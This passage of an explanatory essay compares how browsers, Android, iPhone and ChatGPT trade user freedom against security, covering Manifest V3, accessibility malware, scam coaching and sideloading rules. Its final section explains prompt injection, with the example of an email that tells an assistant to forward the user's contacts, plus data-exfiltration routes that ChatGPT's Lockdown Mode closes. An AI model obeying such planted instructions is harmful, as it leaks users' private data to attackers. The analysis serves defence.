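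When a reader of Mozilla's announcement doubted that the old technologies and separate processes were incompatible, Mozilla's Jorge Villalobos replied that they could coexist, but that most add-ons would be better off with a simpler interface. David Teller, a Firefox developer quoted in *Why Did Mozilla Remove XUL Add-ons?* (2020), gave a bleaker account, in which the growing maintenance work gradually ended efforts to make Firefox secure and fast, and drove away add-on developers too. Both accounts can be true, because Mozilla could have kept the old add-ons and protected users from hostile pages, but only by doing a lot of extra work at each major redesign. Protecting users from hostile add-ons, however, necessarily conflicted with keeping the old ones, because a program that can change the password manager can steal passwords.

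From version 57, released in November 2017, Firefox accepted only add-ons written for WebExtensions, a narrower interface largely compatible with Chrome's. Shortly before the release, the news site Fudzilla reported that only a fifth of Firefox add-ons were ready. Mozilla had admitted in 2015 that many could not yet be rebuilt with the new interface, and had promised to extend it. Commenters on the announcement worried about losing the download manager DownThemAll, keyboard controls modelled on the text editor Vim, and add-ons that arrange tabs in a tree.

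In 2020, one user described having used add-ons for years to choose a different keyboard shortcut for "next tab", until the change made this impossible. Firefox had no setting for it, and the request for one was 20 years old. Changing a shortcut doesn't threaten anyone's security. The user lost the ability because the old system offered it only together with access to everything else, and nobody had built a narrower alternative.

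Mozilla also decided to require its own signature on every add-on, which gave it a chance to review the code first. It planned to let people who write their own add-ons turn this requirement off through a setting in the Developer and Nightly editions and in special unbranded versions. These users could run unreviewed code in Firefox, but not in the edition most people use.

### Chrome's permissions

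Chrome's extension system was more restricted from the start. It followed a design by researchers at Berkeley. According to *Web Security Research*, a copy of the group's own summary, they aimed to limit the harm an attacker could do through a flaw in an extension. The design separates extensions from websites, divides each extension into parts with different privileges, and makes each extension declare the permissions it needs.

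In an extension that translates web pages, the content script works inside the page and has few other powers. A separate part, the core, can use the extension's permissions but doesn't touch pages directly, and the two communicate by sending messages. A hostile page that took over the content script would still have to trick the core before it could read the user's bookmarks. Even tricking the core would fail if the extension had never requested permission to read bookmarks.

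Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed 100 extensions for *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. They also found that two bans would together have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities, with only a modest effect on developers. The first was on scripts that an extension fetches over an unencrypted connection, where somebody on the same network could alter them. The second was on scripts written directly into an extension's own pages, because allowing them means that text copied from a website might run as a script by accident.

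The conflict between extensions and security was therefore fairly easy to reduce when developers were honest but made mistakes. The design offered much less protection against dishonest developers. Permission to read every page gives a dishonest developer the same access as an honest one, and users can't easily judge the honesty of a developer they have never met.

### One request in Manifest V2 and Manifest V3

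Google's next redesign, Manifest V3, was also meant to deal with malicious extensions. Every Chrome extension has a manifest, a file that lists its parts and permissions, and Manifest V3 is a new version of that format. Google announced it in late 2018 and released it for testing in December 2020. The most disputed change affected how ad blockers work.

Suppose a user opens a news page that tries to fetch a script from tracker.example, an advertising company's server. In Manifest V2, the browser pauses the request and passes its details, including the full address, to the user's ad blocker through an interface called webRequest. The ad blocker compares the address with its lists, applies any other logic its developer has written and returns "cancel", and the browser drops the request. The browser also pauses the requests for the news page itself, its pictures and everything else the user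 loads, and passes their details to the ad blocker.

Manifest V3 has an interface called declarativeNetRequest instead. Before the user opens the page, the ad blocker gives the browser a list of rules, including one that blocks scripts from tracker.example when another site requests them. When the news page requests the script, the browser itself applies the rule and drops the request. The ad blocker's code doesn't run and receives no information about what the user is reading. In terms of the customer-list example, Google kept the feature without the "read" step.

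But rules are less flexible than a program. uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, has filters that replace a script with a harmless substitute only if another filter would have blocked it. Manifest V3's rules can't express that condition. Google also limits the number of rules. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) puts the limits at 30,000 for each extension and 330,000 predefined rules shared by all the extensions in a browser, after Google raised them in response to complaints. Another change lets Chrome shut down an extension's background code when it is idle, and ad blocker developers feared that adverts would briefly reappear while the code restarted.

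The privacy benefit also has a large gap. Under Manifest V3, extensions can no longer use webRequest to delay or cancel requests, but those with the right permissions can still use it to watch requests, and can still read pages through content scripts. An honest developer can therefore write an ad blocker that is unable to spy on its users, but this doesn't prevent a dishonest developer from writing an extension that spies.

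### Measured effects on ad blockers

*Privacy vs. Profit*, from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the V2 and V3 versions of four ad blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock. Browsers running the different versions visited the same 114 websites at the same time, in ten rounds that began in November 2024. Another browser had no ad blocker, to show how many adverts and trackers each site would otherwise load.

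On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer adverts and 1.62 more trackers per site. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.92 and p = 0.54). Additional samples of 191 and 185 websites gave similar results, as did a smaller test of uBlock in Firefox. Only Stands changed significantly, from 20.0 blocked trackers per site in V2 to 26.1 in V3. But with eight such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time.

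Finding no significant difference is weaker than showing that there is none. Judging by the published figures, the results are consistent with V3 blocking anywhere from about 4 fewer trackers per site to about 7 more. For scale, both versions of uBlock blocked a median of around 34. The range is wide partly because the analysis treated the groups as if they had visited unrelated sites. Comparing the groups site by site would probably have given a more precise answer.

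The choice of websites is a bigger limitation. The researchers began with 195 and excluded those that redirected visitors, could not be reached or took measures against ad blockers. A program that can adapt should have its greatest advantage over a list of rules on sites that take such measures. The experiment also covered only home pages, default settings and display adverts, so it didn't test video adverts or filters that users write themselves.

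The researchers also compared 100 pairs of screenshots. Empty boxes left by blocked adverts appeared only in the V3 version in 14 pairs, and only in the V2 version in 2. They found no noteworthy flickering. V2 ad blockers removed legitimate content in four cases and V3 ad blockers in one.

These results are reassuring for someone who installs an ad blocker and never changes its settings. They don't contradict uBlock Origin's developer, Raymond Hill, who has said that a V3 version can't reproduce everything the original does, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. The V3 version, uBlock Origin Lite, can block as many trackers as the original on an ordinary home page but still lack tools that an expert uses on a difficult page.

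### What malicious extensions can still do

*Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) found that 290 of the past malicious extensions it examined, or 56%, could still function in V3 if their manifests declared which of the extension's files web pages may load. It also demonstrated a way for a V3 extension to include third-party resources. The failure of the other 44% is only weak evidence that V3 keeps attackers out, because their developers could rewrite them, much as ad blocker developers rewrote theirs.

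The Next Web supports Google's case with the example of Save Image As Type, an extension with hundreds of thousands of users. A group calling itself Karma hijacked it and changed it to steal commissions on users' online purchases. The change went undetected for months. The hijacking shows how dangerous extensions can be, but it is less clear that V3 would have helped. The Next Web reported it in June 2026, almost a year after Chrome disabled V2 extensions for ordinary users, so the hijacked extension probably used V3. An extension can also change hands or receive an update after the user has decided to trust it, and neither manifest version prevents that.

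### The end of Manifest V2

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Chrome began disabling V2 extensions for ordinary users in October 2024 but let them turn the extensions back on. Chrome 138 removed that option in July 2025, and Chrome 139 removed a policy that had let companies keep V2 for longer. Some users continued to run V2 extensions by changing hidden settings, but Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*, reported that Google had begun to remove those settings too. Google scheduled the last of the settings for removal in Chrome 150 and 151, in the summer of 2026.

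CyberInsider (2026) confirmed that Google removed the remaining V2 extensions, including uBlock Origin, from its store on 31 August 2026. People who use Chrome 138 or earlier can keep their installed copies, but these no longer receive updates from the store. Old browsers also don't get security fixes, so keeping one is a bad trade-off for anyone who wants an ad blocker partly for protection.

Microsoft's Edge has begun disabling uBlock Origin, according to *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions* (2026), and Opera may follow. Firefox still supports V2 and lets V3 extensions inspect and block requests with their own code. Brave, which is based on Chromium, has a built-in ad blocker. Users don't have to give an outside developer access to their traffic, but they depend on Brave to decide what the blocker can do.

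### Companies keep request blocking

Google removed Manifest V2 even for companies, but it let them keep blocking requests with an extension's own code. *Manifest v2 Sunset June 2025 and webRequestBlocking for Enterprise* quotes Google's original plan to forbid this in consumer extensions but allow it in extensions that an administrator installs by policy. The exception applies to V3 extensions, so it survived the end of V2.

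Chrome appears likely to keep webRequestBlocking for extensions installed by policy, at least for now. In *Hard deadline for webRequestBlocking (Manifest V2 logic) in Enterprise/Education Policy?* (Andersen, 2025), a developer of school web filters asked on behalf of Danish municipalities about a deadline for its removal. Oliver Dunk of Google's Chrome extensions team replied in December 2025 that Google had no plans to remove the feature for these extensions and would support it for the foreseeable future.

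An individual can't easily use the same route. In a reply to Adrien C. (2025), in *Deploying an extension using blocking webRequest without GPO*, another developer explained that users can set the necessary Windows registry entry by hand, but the computer must also be under enterprise management. This condition presumably makes the exception harder for malware to abuse. It also excludes a person who has read uBlock Origin's code, trusts its developer and would accept the risk.

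Chrome therefore still contains the code for blocking requests the old way, and Google still maintains it. The guarantee is weaker on a managed computer, because the administrator has decided to trust the extension and Chrome doesn't prevent it from misusing what it sees. Many products give administrators finer control than they give individuals, and here administrators get it by taking over responsibility for part of the protection.

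### A separate switch for user scripts

Google was more generous to individuals with user scripts, small programs that people write or download to change how particular websites look or behave. An extension such as Tampermonkey manages the scripts and runs them on the right pages. According to Google's documentation, the User Scripts interface allows arbitrary code, including code that did not come with the extension, unlike other ways for an extension to run code in a page. Google can't review such a script in advance because the user may not have written it yet.

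At first, users had to turn on Chrome's Developer Mode, a single switch for the whole browser, before any extension could run user scripts. Lulejian (2025), in *Enabling chrome.userScripts in Chrome Extensions is changing*, acknowledged several problems with this. The switch also controlled other developer features, many companies preferred to keep it off, and it applied even to extensions the user had not yet installed. If someone turned on Developer Mode for Tampermonkey and later added a discount finder that requested the user-scripts permission, the discount finder could run unreviewed code without asking again. This permission doesn't trigger its own warning when the user installs an extension, according to Tampermonkey's *Permission to execute userscripts*.

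Since Chrome 138, each extension has had its own "Allow User Scripts" switch. It is off for newly installed extensions, so the discount finder would have to persuade the user to turn it on. But for people who already had Developer Mode on, Chrome turned on the switch for every installed extension that had the permission. This kept existing scripts working but also preserved any access that users had given by accident.

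Windows Report's *Chrome soon lets you enable or disable User Scripts Per Extension* quotes the text beside the switch, which warns that the extension will be able to run code Google has not reviewed and that only people who know what they are doing should enable it. Ad blockers also benefit from the switch, which AdGuard uses to support custom filters and JavaScript rules in V3.

Google was stricter with a feature that malware could turn on without the user. Chrome used to accept an instruction called --load-extension, which loaded an unreviewed extension when the browser started. According to Google's *What's happening in Chrome Extensions, June 2025* (2025), Google removed it in Chrome 137 because malware often abused it, and gave developers other ways to load extensions for testing. The user-scripts switch at least requires someone to open an extension's settings and decide about that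 extension.

### The dispute over Google's motives

*Agentic AI* (2026) notes that critics have contested Google's stated reasons for Manifest V3, which are security, privacy and speed. The speed argument looks weak for ad blockers. *Privacy vs. Profit* cites earlier research by Borgolte and Feamster, which found that V2 ad blockers did not significantly slow the browser. The security argument is stronger, because code that can read every request can steal a lot of data if its author is malicious or someone hijacks it.

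Critics reply that Google earns most of its money from advertising, an estimated $239.5 billion in 2025 according to The Next Web, and that ad blockers reduce that income. They add that ad blockers are themselves a security measure. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has recommended them as a defence against malicious adverts. A change that makes extensions safer but ad blockers weaker could therefore leave some users less safe overall.

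Neither account of Google's motives fits all the evidence. If Google mainly wanted to stop ad blocking, it is odd that it raised the limits on rules after ad blocker developers complained, and the Frankfurt experiment suggests that ordinary users lost little. But extensions can still watch requests, so a wish to stop them from spying doesn't fully explain the change either. *Privacy vs. Profit* concludes that the motive is unclear because outsiders can't see how Google made the decision.

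Classifying the conflict doesn't require knowing the motive. An extension that can read every page and send data anywhere is in the same necessary conflict as the unrestricted plug-in, and so are third-party tools for AI agents with that much freedom. An extension can block known trackers without seeing the user's browsing, though less flexibly. Withholding the more flexible kind of blocking from individuals is a chosen conflict, because Google maintains that kind for companies and Firefox offers it to everyone, although in both cases somebody has to trust the extension.

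An obvious compromise is to add a switch like the one for user scripts, letting individuals allow request blocking for one extension at a time after a similar warning. Google already lets individuals permit unreviewed code, which seems at least as dangerous as cancelling requests. The best objection is probably that many more people would use the new switch. User scripts are a specialist interest, whereas uBlock Origin had more than 40 million users on Chrome. If that many people got used to clicking past a serious warning, malicious extensions could ask for the same permission and often get it. Mozilla has accepted this risk in Firefox for years, so comparing how often malicious extensions harm users of the two browsers would be a good way to find out how serious it is.

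## Phone permissions and outside apps: broad access, and warnings that scammers talk people past

Phone users, like people who install browser extensions, have to decide how far to trust a stranger's code. This is harder on a phone because some permissions are so broad that granting one effectively gives a dishonest developer control of the phone. Scammers can also make it harder by calling users and persuading them to ignore the warnings. On Android, Google has responded to both problems by moving from warnings towards delays and, for people who turn on Advanced Protection, blocks.

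### From one install screen to separate requests

On early versions of Android, users had to accept all of an app's permissions or go without the app. The developer listed the permissions the app needed, and Android displayed the list before installation. If a torch app's list included access to contacts, the user could not install the app and refuse that access.

This only worked if people read and understood the list. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions meant. Felt and colleagues concluded that the warnings didn't help most people make correct decisions, although a notable minority noticed them and understood them reasonably well.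 Those people could warn others about a malicious app in reviews, but too late to help its first victims.

Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved requests for sensitive permissions to the time of use. A messaging app now asks for camera access when the user first tries to take a picture, and the user can refuse and still send messages. Later versions let users allow access to the camera, microphone or location just once. These requests are easier to judge because the user has usually just done something that explains them.

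The prompts mostly control the "read" step in the example of the plug-in and the customer list. Android treats internet access as routine and grants it without asking, so users normally can't keep an app but block the "send" step. GrapheneOS lets users turn off an app's network access, so the control is feasible on Android. However, an app without network access may still be able to pass data to another app that has it.

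### What the accessibility interface lets an app do

People who can't see a screen or use their hands need software that can operate every other app for them. Android supports this through an interface called AccessibilityService. Once the user turns on an accessibility app in the phone's settings, Android notifies it when a window opens or some text changes. The app can also retrieve the contents of the screen as a structured list of text, buttons and boxes, and can have Android tap, type or swipe.

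| Ability | Assistive app | Automation tool | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what is happening | Announces that a window has opened | Starts a routine when a certain app opens | Notices that a banking app has opened |
| Read the screen | Speaks a message aloud | Checks whether a delivery has arrived | Copies a balance or a confirmation code |
| Tap, type and swipe | Presses a button on a spoken command | Fills in the same form every day | Sends money to a stranger |

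Assistive apps wouldn't work with much less access. A screen reader, for example, has to be able to read banking apps so that blind people can use them.

Suppose someone grants accessibility access to a fake parcel tracker. When the victim opens a banking app, the tracker records the password. Later it opens the banking app itself, starts a transfer and reads the confirmation code sent by text message. Malware has also used this access to press "Allow" on its own requests for further permissions, in which case separate prompts offer little protection.

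Many legitimate apps use the same interface to work around Android's limits. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) lists automation tools, antivirus apps and launchers (apps that replace the home screen). Another example is dynamicSpot, which imitates the iPhone's Dynamic Island by showing notifications from other apps in a floating pop-up. A user who wants only the pop-up has to give dynamicSpot the same abilities as the fake parcel tracker.

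### How Google narrowed the interface

Google first restricted access based on where an app came from. Since Android 13, released in 2022, an app from a downloaded file can't receive accessibility access until the user opens the app's information page and chooses to allow restricted settings. Apps from stores were exempt, and Android recognised them by the installation method that stores use. In 2023 the security company ThreatFabric described SecuriDropper, a criminal service that avoided the restriction by installing malware the way a store would.

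Since Android 14, developers have been able to mark part of an app's screen, such as a bank's, as sensitive. Android then hides that part from accessibility services that don't present themselves as tools for disabled people. An automation tool keeps working everywhere else, but the bank's app is protected only if its developers use the feature.

Android 17 goes further for people who use Advanced Protection. It refuses accessibility access to any app that isn't classified as an accessibility tool, and withdraws access the user has already granted. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* tested this with dynamicSpot on two phones with Advanced Protection on. The app still worked on a Pixel 10 Pro running Android 16, but on a Pixel 9a running the Android 17 beta, the tester could not give it the access it needed.

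Developers classify their own apps by adding a declaration, so a malware developer could declare an app to be a screen reader. Google therefore limits access to "verified accessibility tools". Advanced Protection also blocks apps from unknown sources, which probably helps because an app with a false declaration would usually have to pass a store's review.

The block also affects security software. The antivirus company Bitdefender warns that its Android app loses Web Protection, Chat Protection and App Anomaly Detection under Android 17's Advanced Protection. People who care enough about security to pay for an extra product can therefore lose some of its features by turning on Google's hardened mode. Bitdefender is looking for a way to support both.

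### Whether narrower interfaces could serve these apps

Password managers show that a narrower interface can work. They used to rely on Android's accessibility permission to find login boxes and fill them in. In 2017, Android 8 introduced a separate autofill interface that passes the details of a form to the user's chosen password manager. The password manager can then fill in logins without being able to press buttons in every app.

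The same approach could probably restore much of what Bitdefender lost. Advanced Protection requires Google's Scam Detection, which, according to Google, monitors notifications from supported chat apps and warns about likely scams, so some useful chat protection is possible without control of the whole screen. Google could also let users add another company's list of dangerous sites to the phishing check in Advanced Protection, much as Chrome now accepts an ad blocker's rules and applies them itself. Users now keep Google's versions of these services and lose a competitor's, which is a reason to want the narrower interfaces even if Google's versions are good. App Anomaly Detection would be harder to accommodate because it has to observe what other apps are doing.

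Android already has separate permissions for reading notifications and for drawing over other apps, dynamicSpot's two main functions. But ordinary apps can't draw over the status bar at the top of the screen, which is probably why dynamicSpot needs accessibility access. Google could reserve a small area there for outside apps, though it would have to prevent them from imitating system messages. Even then, the notification permission would be risky, because notifications often contain confirmation codes.

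These conflicts can be resolved, but somebody has to build and maintain an interface for each purpose. General automation tools are more difficult because their users want to automate tasks that neither Google nor the tool's developer has thought of, so no list of purposes will cover them. A tool that can press any button in any app necessarily conflicts with a guarantee that outside code can't operate the user's banking app. Letting users limit the tool to a few chosen apps would avoid most of that conflict. Android 14 already lets a bank hide its app's screen from such tools, but users don't have a similar control.

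### Why a warning fails during a scam call

Sideloading usually means downloading a file and opening it, which Android has long allowed after a warning. A warning can help someone who is about to make a mistake alone, but many fraud victims have a scammer guiding them. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) describes scammers who threaten the victim with financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a relative, then stay on the phone and coach the victim to dismiss the warnings and turn off security settings before there is time to think or ask for help.

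Better wording won't solve this problem, because an expert installing an unusual app and a victim following a scammer's instructions press the same buttons and enter the same PIN. The phone has no direct way to tell them apart, just as Arbitrary Code Guard can't tell a compiler from an attacker. If the phone displays a question, the scammer can supply the answer. The scammer might also prepare the victim for the warning by saying that the bank's new security app always triggers it.

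A vendor therefore needs a condition that an expert can meet easily but a scammer can't easily talk someone through, such as not being on a phone call. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*, reports that Android already stopped people from turning on accessibility, or turning off the malware scanner Google Play Protect, during calls with unknown contacts. In December 2026 Google also blocked access during calls to Developer options, a menu containing many of the settings an expert needs and a scammer would like to change.

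This restriction is only a minor inconvenience for experts, who can finish their calls first. But a scammer can tell the victim to hang up, change the setting and wait for another call. Victims would then have to carry out the steps alone, and some would presumably get stuck or become suspicious.

### Developer verification and the one-day wait

Google's larger response is its developer verification programme, which requires developers to confirm their identity with Google and register their apps. A service on the phone then checks whether each new app belongs to a verified developer. The rules apply to certified Android devices (those that come with Google's own apps and services) running Android 7 or later.

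The programme began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Google (2026), the first phase covers installations from seven stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, quotes Google's plan to begin a worldwide rollout in January 2027 and extend the check to every installation source over several months. The check therefore starts with large stores and is due to cover all sideloaded apps, which Google considers more dangerous, only later.

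Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow, which launched in August 2026. It is a one-time procedure, and most of its steps are meant to interfere with a scam:

| Step | Intended effect on a scam |
|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode and find the setting | Prevents a victim from disabling the check with one tap |
| Confirm that nobody is giving instructions | Prompts the victim to think about the caller |
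| Restart the phone and authenticate | Ends the call and any remote access |
| Wait 24 hours, then authenticate again | Gives the victim time to calm down or ask somebody |
| Allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely | None; the user now gets an ordinary warning with each such app |

The restart and the wait matter most, because the scammer can't get round them by telling the victim what to press. They ensure that nobody can talk a user through the whole procedure in a single call, though a patient scammer could call back the next day. Guaranteeing that nobody ever installs malware under pressure would be incompatible with sideloading, since users can be persuaded to use any override available to them. The procedure delays an experienced user by about a day, once per phone.

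Developers can also avoid the wait by using the Android Debug Bridge (adb), which installs apps from a computer connected to the phone (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). A scammer could try to coach someone through adb, but the victim would need a computer and some unfamiliar software, both of which developers usually have already.

Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing government identification if they share their apps with only a limited number of devices. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google raised this limit from 20 to 50. A teacher could give an app to a class, but a volunteer whose free app has a thousand users would need full verification, or users willing to go through the advanced flow.

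### Google's evidence

Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) reports that the company found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. This is good evidence that sideloading as a whole is riskier. But "sideloaded sources" presumably includes both carefully run catalogues and links in scam messages, so the average says little about how risky any particular source is. The figure also doesn't show how much of the malware would disappear if developers had to identify themselves.

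Forsythe cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. These figures cover all scams, including many in which nobody installs an app. The argument for the one-day wait is convincing, but it is based on how scams work, and Forsythe's post gives no estimate of how many the wait would stop. A trial comparing fraud losses with and without the wait would be much better evidence, and Google could make that comparison during the staggered rollout.

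Google also reports that registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installations, which suggests that most people will rarely notice the change. Many apps could still be affected, because one app with a hundred million installations counts as much as a million apps with a hundred each.

### The objections of F-Droid and others

F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, has been among the programme's strongest critics. Its staff review an app's published source code, build the app from that code and usually sign the result with F-Droid's own cryptographic key. F-Droid argues that it can't force volunteer developers to register with Google. It also won't register their apps for them, because that would in effect take over the exclusive right to distribute them.

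F-Droid predicted in September 2025 that the rules would end the project and leave its users with no way to install apps. The advanced flow makes that less likely, because a user who completes it once can install unregistered apps indefinitely. F-Droid may still lose many newcomers, who would have to search through a developer menu and wait a day before trying their first unregistered app.

The dispute over malware is partly about how much identification achieves. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* points out that registration doesn't stop anyone from distributing a malicious app the first time. It only slows down developers Google has already caught, and they can create or buy another account. Google likewise says it aims to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymity to spread harm repeatedly. The effect therefore depends on how much a new identity costs compared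 with what each malicious app earns. If a gang makes $20,000 from an app before Google blocks it and can buy a verified account for $500, it will carry on, though small-time criminals might give up.

F-Droid offers users a different kind of assurance from Google's check, which shows only who registered an app. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) describes how F-Droid rebuilds apps from source and tests whether the results match bit for bit. A match shows that an app comes from the published code, which anyone can inspect. It doesn't show that the code is harmless or that anyone has inspected it closely.

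Critics also object to the power this gives Google. F-Droid notes that Google's terms let it end a developer's access for distributing malware but don't define malware. F-Droid fears that Google could one day apply the term to ad blockers. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, complains that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the option at any time. Nothing suggests that it plans to, but people who depend on the override have only Google's assurance that it will remain available.

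The developers of LineageOS, a version of Android without Google's services, take a more moderate view. Holwerda (2026), in *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification*, quotes them as saying that fraud is a real problem and that restricting developers may also be convenient for Google. They don't claim to know Google's reasoning. LineageOS itself is unaffected because it doesn't include the verification service.

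### Two alternatives

F-Droid mentions two less restrictive designs. In one, Play Protect would check new apps more closely if they have powerful permissions or come from suspicious places. An unregistered notes app with no special access would install normally, while an unregistered app that requested accessibility access would face more checks. Google tried something similar in Singapore in 2024, when Play Protect began blocking apps that requested access to text messages, notifications or accessibility features if people had downloaded them through browsers, messaging apps or file managers.

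This design would spare most hobbyists while stopping the most dangerous apps. It would miss a fake banking app that asks for a password, because showing a login page requires no special permission, so Google could reasonably argue that it also needs verification. But the design still weakens the case for applying the same one-day wait to every unregistered app, whatever the app can do.

In the other design, users would choose which verifiers to trust. One person could accept apps that F-Droid has checked, and another could rely on a bank or an employer. A scammer could coach a victim to add a fake verifier, so adding one would need a delay like the one in the advanced flow. After that, the user could install any app the verifier had approved, which is safer than allowing all unregistered apps.

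A similar argument about AI assistants is under way in the European Union. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the European Commission will require Android to open powerful features, including screen automation, to other companies' AI apps. Some features would be available only to apps that pass a qualification process, which independent certifiers could run, but users could choose to bypass it. Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes "a gift to scammers".

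Their concern is reasonable, because screen automation gives an app much the same power that banking malware gets from accessibility permissions. But Google lets users override its restriction on unregistered apps, and relies on a restart and a day's wait to make that safe. The objection would be much stronger if the Commission's rules prevented Google from adding similar delays to screen automation. Google also has its own AI services to protect from competition, so it is not a neutral judge of which assistants should get this access.

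### The three-hour pause

Installing an app from an unknown source used to require turning Advanced Protection off. In July 2026, Android Authority's *Google is making Advanced Protection easier to live with* (2026) reported that the code of Google Play Services contained an unreleased option to pause the protections for three hours, after which they would be restored automatically. On 1 December, Lee and Farafonova (2026) announced in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* that the option was rolling out to Android 17 devices that receive that month's update.

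Advanced Protection turns back on after a three-hour pause, so people no longer have to remember to turn it on again after installing an app (Keverenge, 2026, *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it*). The pause does less to protect people whom scammers coach into using it, since three hours is plenty of time to get malware onto a phone. It also exposes the phone to every other threat the mode covers, even if the user wanted to relax only one restriction.

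Advanced Protection also blocks updates to apps that originally came from unknown sources, so someone who installs a sideloaded app during a pause will probably need another pause for each update, including security fixes. Apps that need accessibility access will benefit even less from a pause. Android withdraws that access when Advanced Protection is on, so dynamicSpot and Bitdefender's three features should stop working again when the pause ends.

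The pause is also much shorter than the 24-hour wait for unregistered apps. A user who hasn't completed the advanced flow may have to start it, wait a day and then pause Advanced Protection to install the app. This is tedious but workable for one app. It would not suit someone who tests new software every day, and a developer at high risk of attack might do better with two phones.

### How the iPhone avoids some of these conflicts

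Apple gave outside apps narrower access from the start, though not in every respect. iPhone apps have always needed permission to get the user's location, but until 2012 they could read the address book without asking. Apple has never offered outside apps a counterpart to Android's accessibility interface, and it builds the screen reader and voice control itself.

When Apple does open a feature to other developers, it often separates reading data from sending it. An outside keyboard handles much of what the user types, so Apple gives it no network access by default. The keyboard can correct spelling but can't send the text anywhere unless the user grants it full access. An app that identifies nuisance callers supplies a list of numbers, and the iPhone checks each incoming call against the list, so the app doesn't need to know who is calling. These designs correspond to the middle rows of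 the plug-in table.

Apple's automation app, Shortcuts, can link actions that other developers have chosen to make available, such as creating a note. This is safer than letting a tool press any button on the screen, but less capable, because a user can't automate an app whose developer has provided no actions.

Apple allows outside app stores mainly where the law requires it, as in the European Union since 2024 and Japan since December 2025. Even there, Apple checks the apps before people can install them. Developers who want to run their own unreviewed apps use Developer Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022. Turning it on requires a restart and a confirmation. An app installed with a free developer account stops working after seven days unless the user reinstalls it, while a paid account allows longer use. These limits let developers test their apps but make it inconvenient to distribute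 unreviewed apps to the public.

Ordinary iPhones don't allow outside accessibility services, so Apple's Lockdown Mode doesn't have to block them and has less to remove than Android's Advanced Protection. iPhone users never have to choose between the hardened mode and a tool like dynamicSpot, because they can't have the tool at all.

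## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and Developer Mode: when the blocked feature is the way data leaves

An attacker has to get an app onto a phone before misusing the phone's accessibility permission. Attacking an AI assistant can be easier, because a few sentences on a web page may be enough. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode deals with this mainly by cutting ChatGPT's connections to the outside world, while Developer Mode is for adding them.

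### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A language model receives the user's request, files and search results as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from material it is only meant to work on. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, one email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's contacts to a stranger.

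Whether this leads to a theft depends on what else the assistant can do. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data to the attacker. An assistant that lacks any one of these can't be used for such a theft, because it has no private data to steal, can't receive the attacker's instructions, or can't send the data out even if it obeys them. Spera's proof about AI systems covers combinations like this, in which each capability is harmless without the others.

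Meta published a related guideline in October 2025, the Agents Rule of Two. It also lists three properties an agent can have: it processes untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate with the outside. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these in a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised, and a person might have to approve its actions.

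The main difference is that Meta's third property includes changing things. The Rule of Two therefore covers a planted instruction that gets an assistant to delete a customer database, which the trifecta leaves out because no data has left. Neither is a complete test of safety, since an agent with no private data could still follow a planted instruction to post a false announcement on a company's website.

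### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Willison argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. Lockdown Mode takes this approach by closing or narrowing most of the ways ChatGPT could send data out. Users can still work on confidential files and read material from the web.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How data could leave without the limit |
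|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | The address of a live page can contain private data |
| Images in answers | No images from the web, and ordinary answers may show none | Loading an image sends a request to the site that hosts it |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Both can contact many outside sites during one task |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even with the user's approval | The program could send data to any server |
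| File downloads for data analysis | Off | The request for the file goes to an outside server |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections | Each call passes data to the app |

Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI explains that opening a stored copy sends no live request outside the network it controls, so an attacker who runs the original website receives nothing, even if the model has followed the attacker's instructions. However, some pages are missing or out of date, so the mode is of little use for checking this morning's share prices.

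Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or image generation. The first two mainly bring information into a chat, so leaving them on is consistent with blocking the ways data leaves. Users can still share a conversation manually. OpenAI may still use conversations to improve its models unless the user turns that off separately, so Lockdown Mode is not a general privacy setting.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has a separate control that lets developers limit the agent to chosen websites and certain kinds of request. OpenAI doesn't explain the exemption, but programmers often need an agent that can download software packages and look up documentation. If someone turns on Lockdown Mode but gives Codex wide network access, any data Codex can read could still be sent out.

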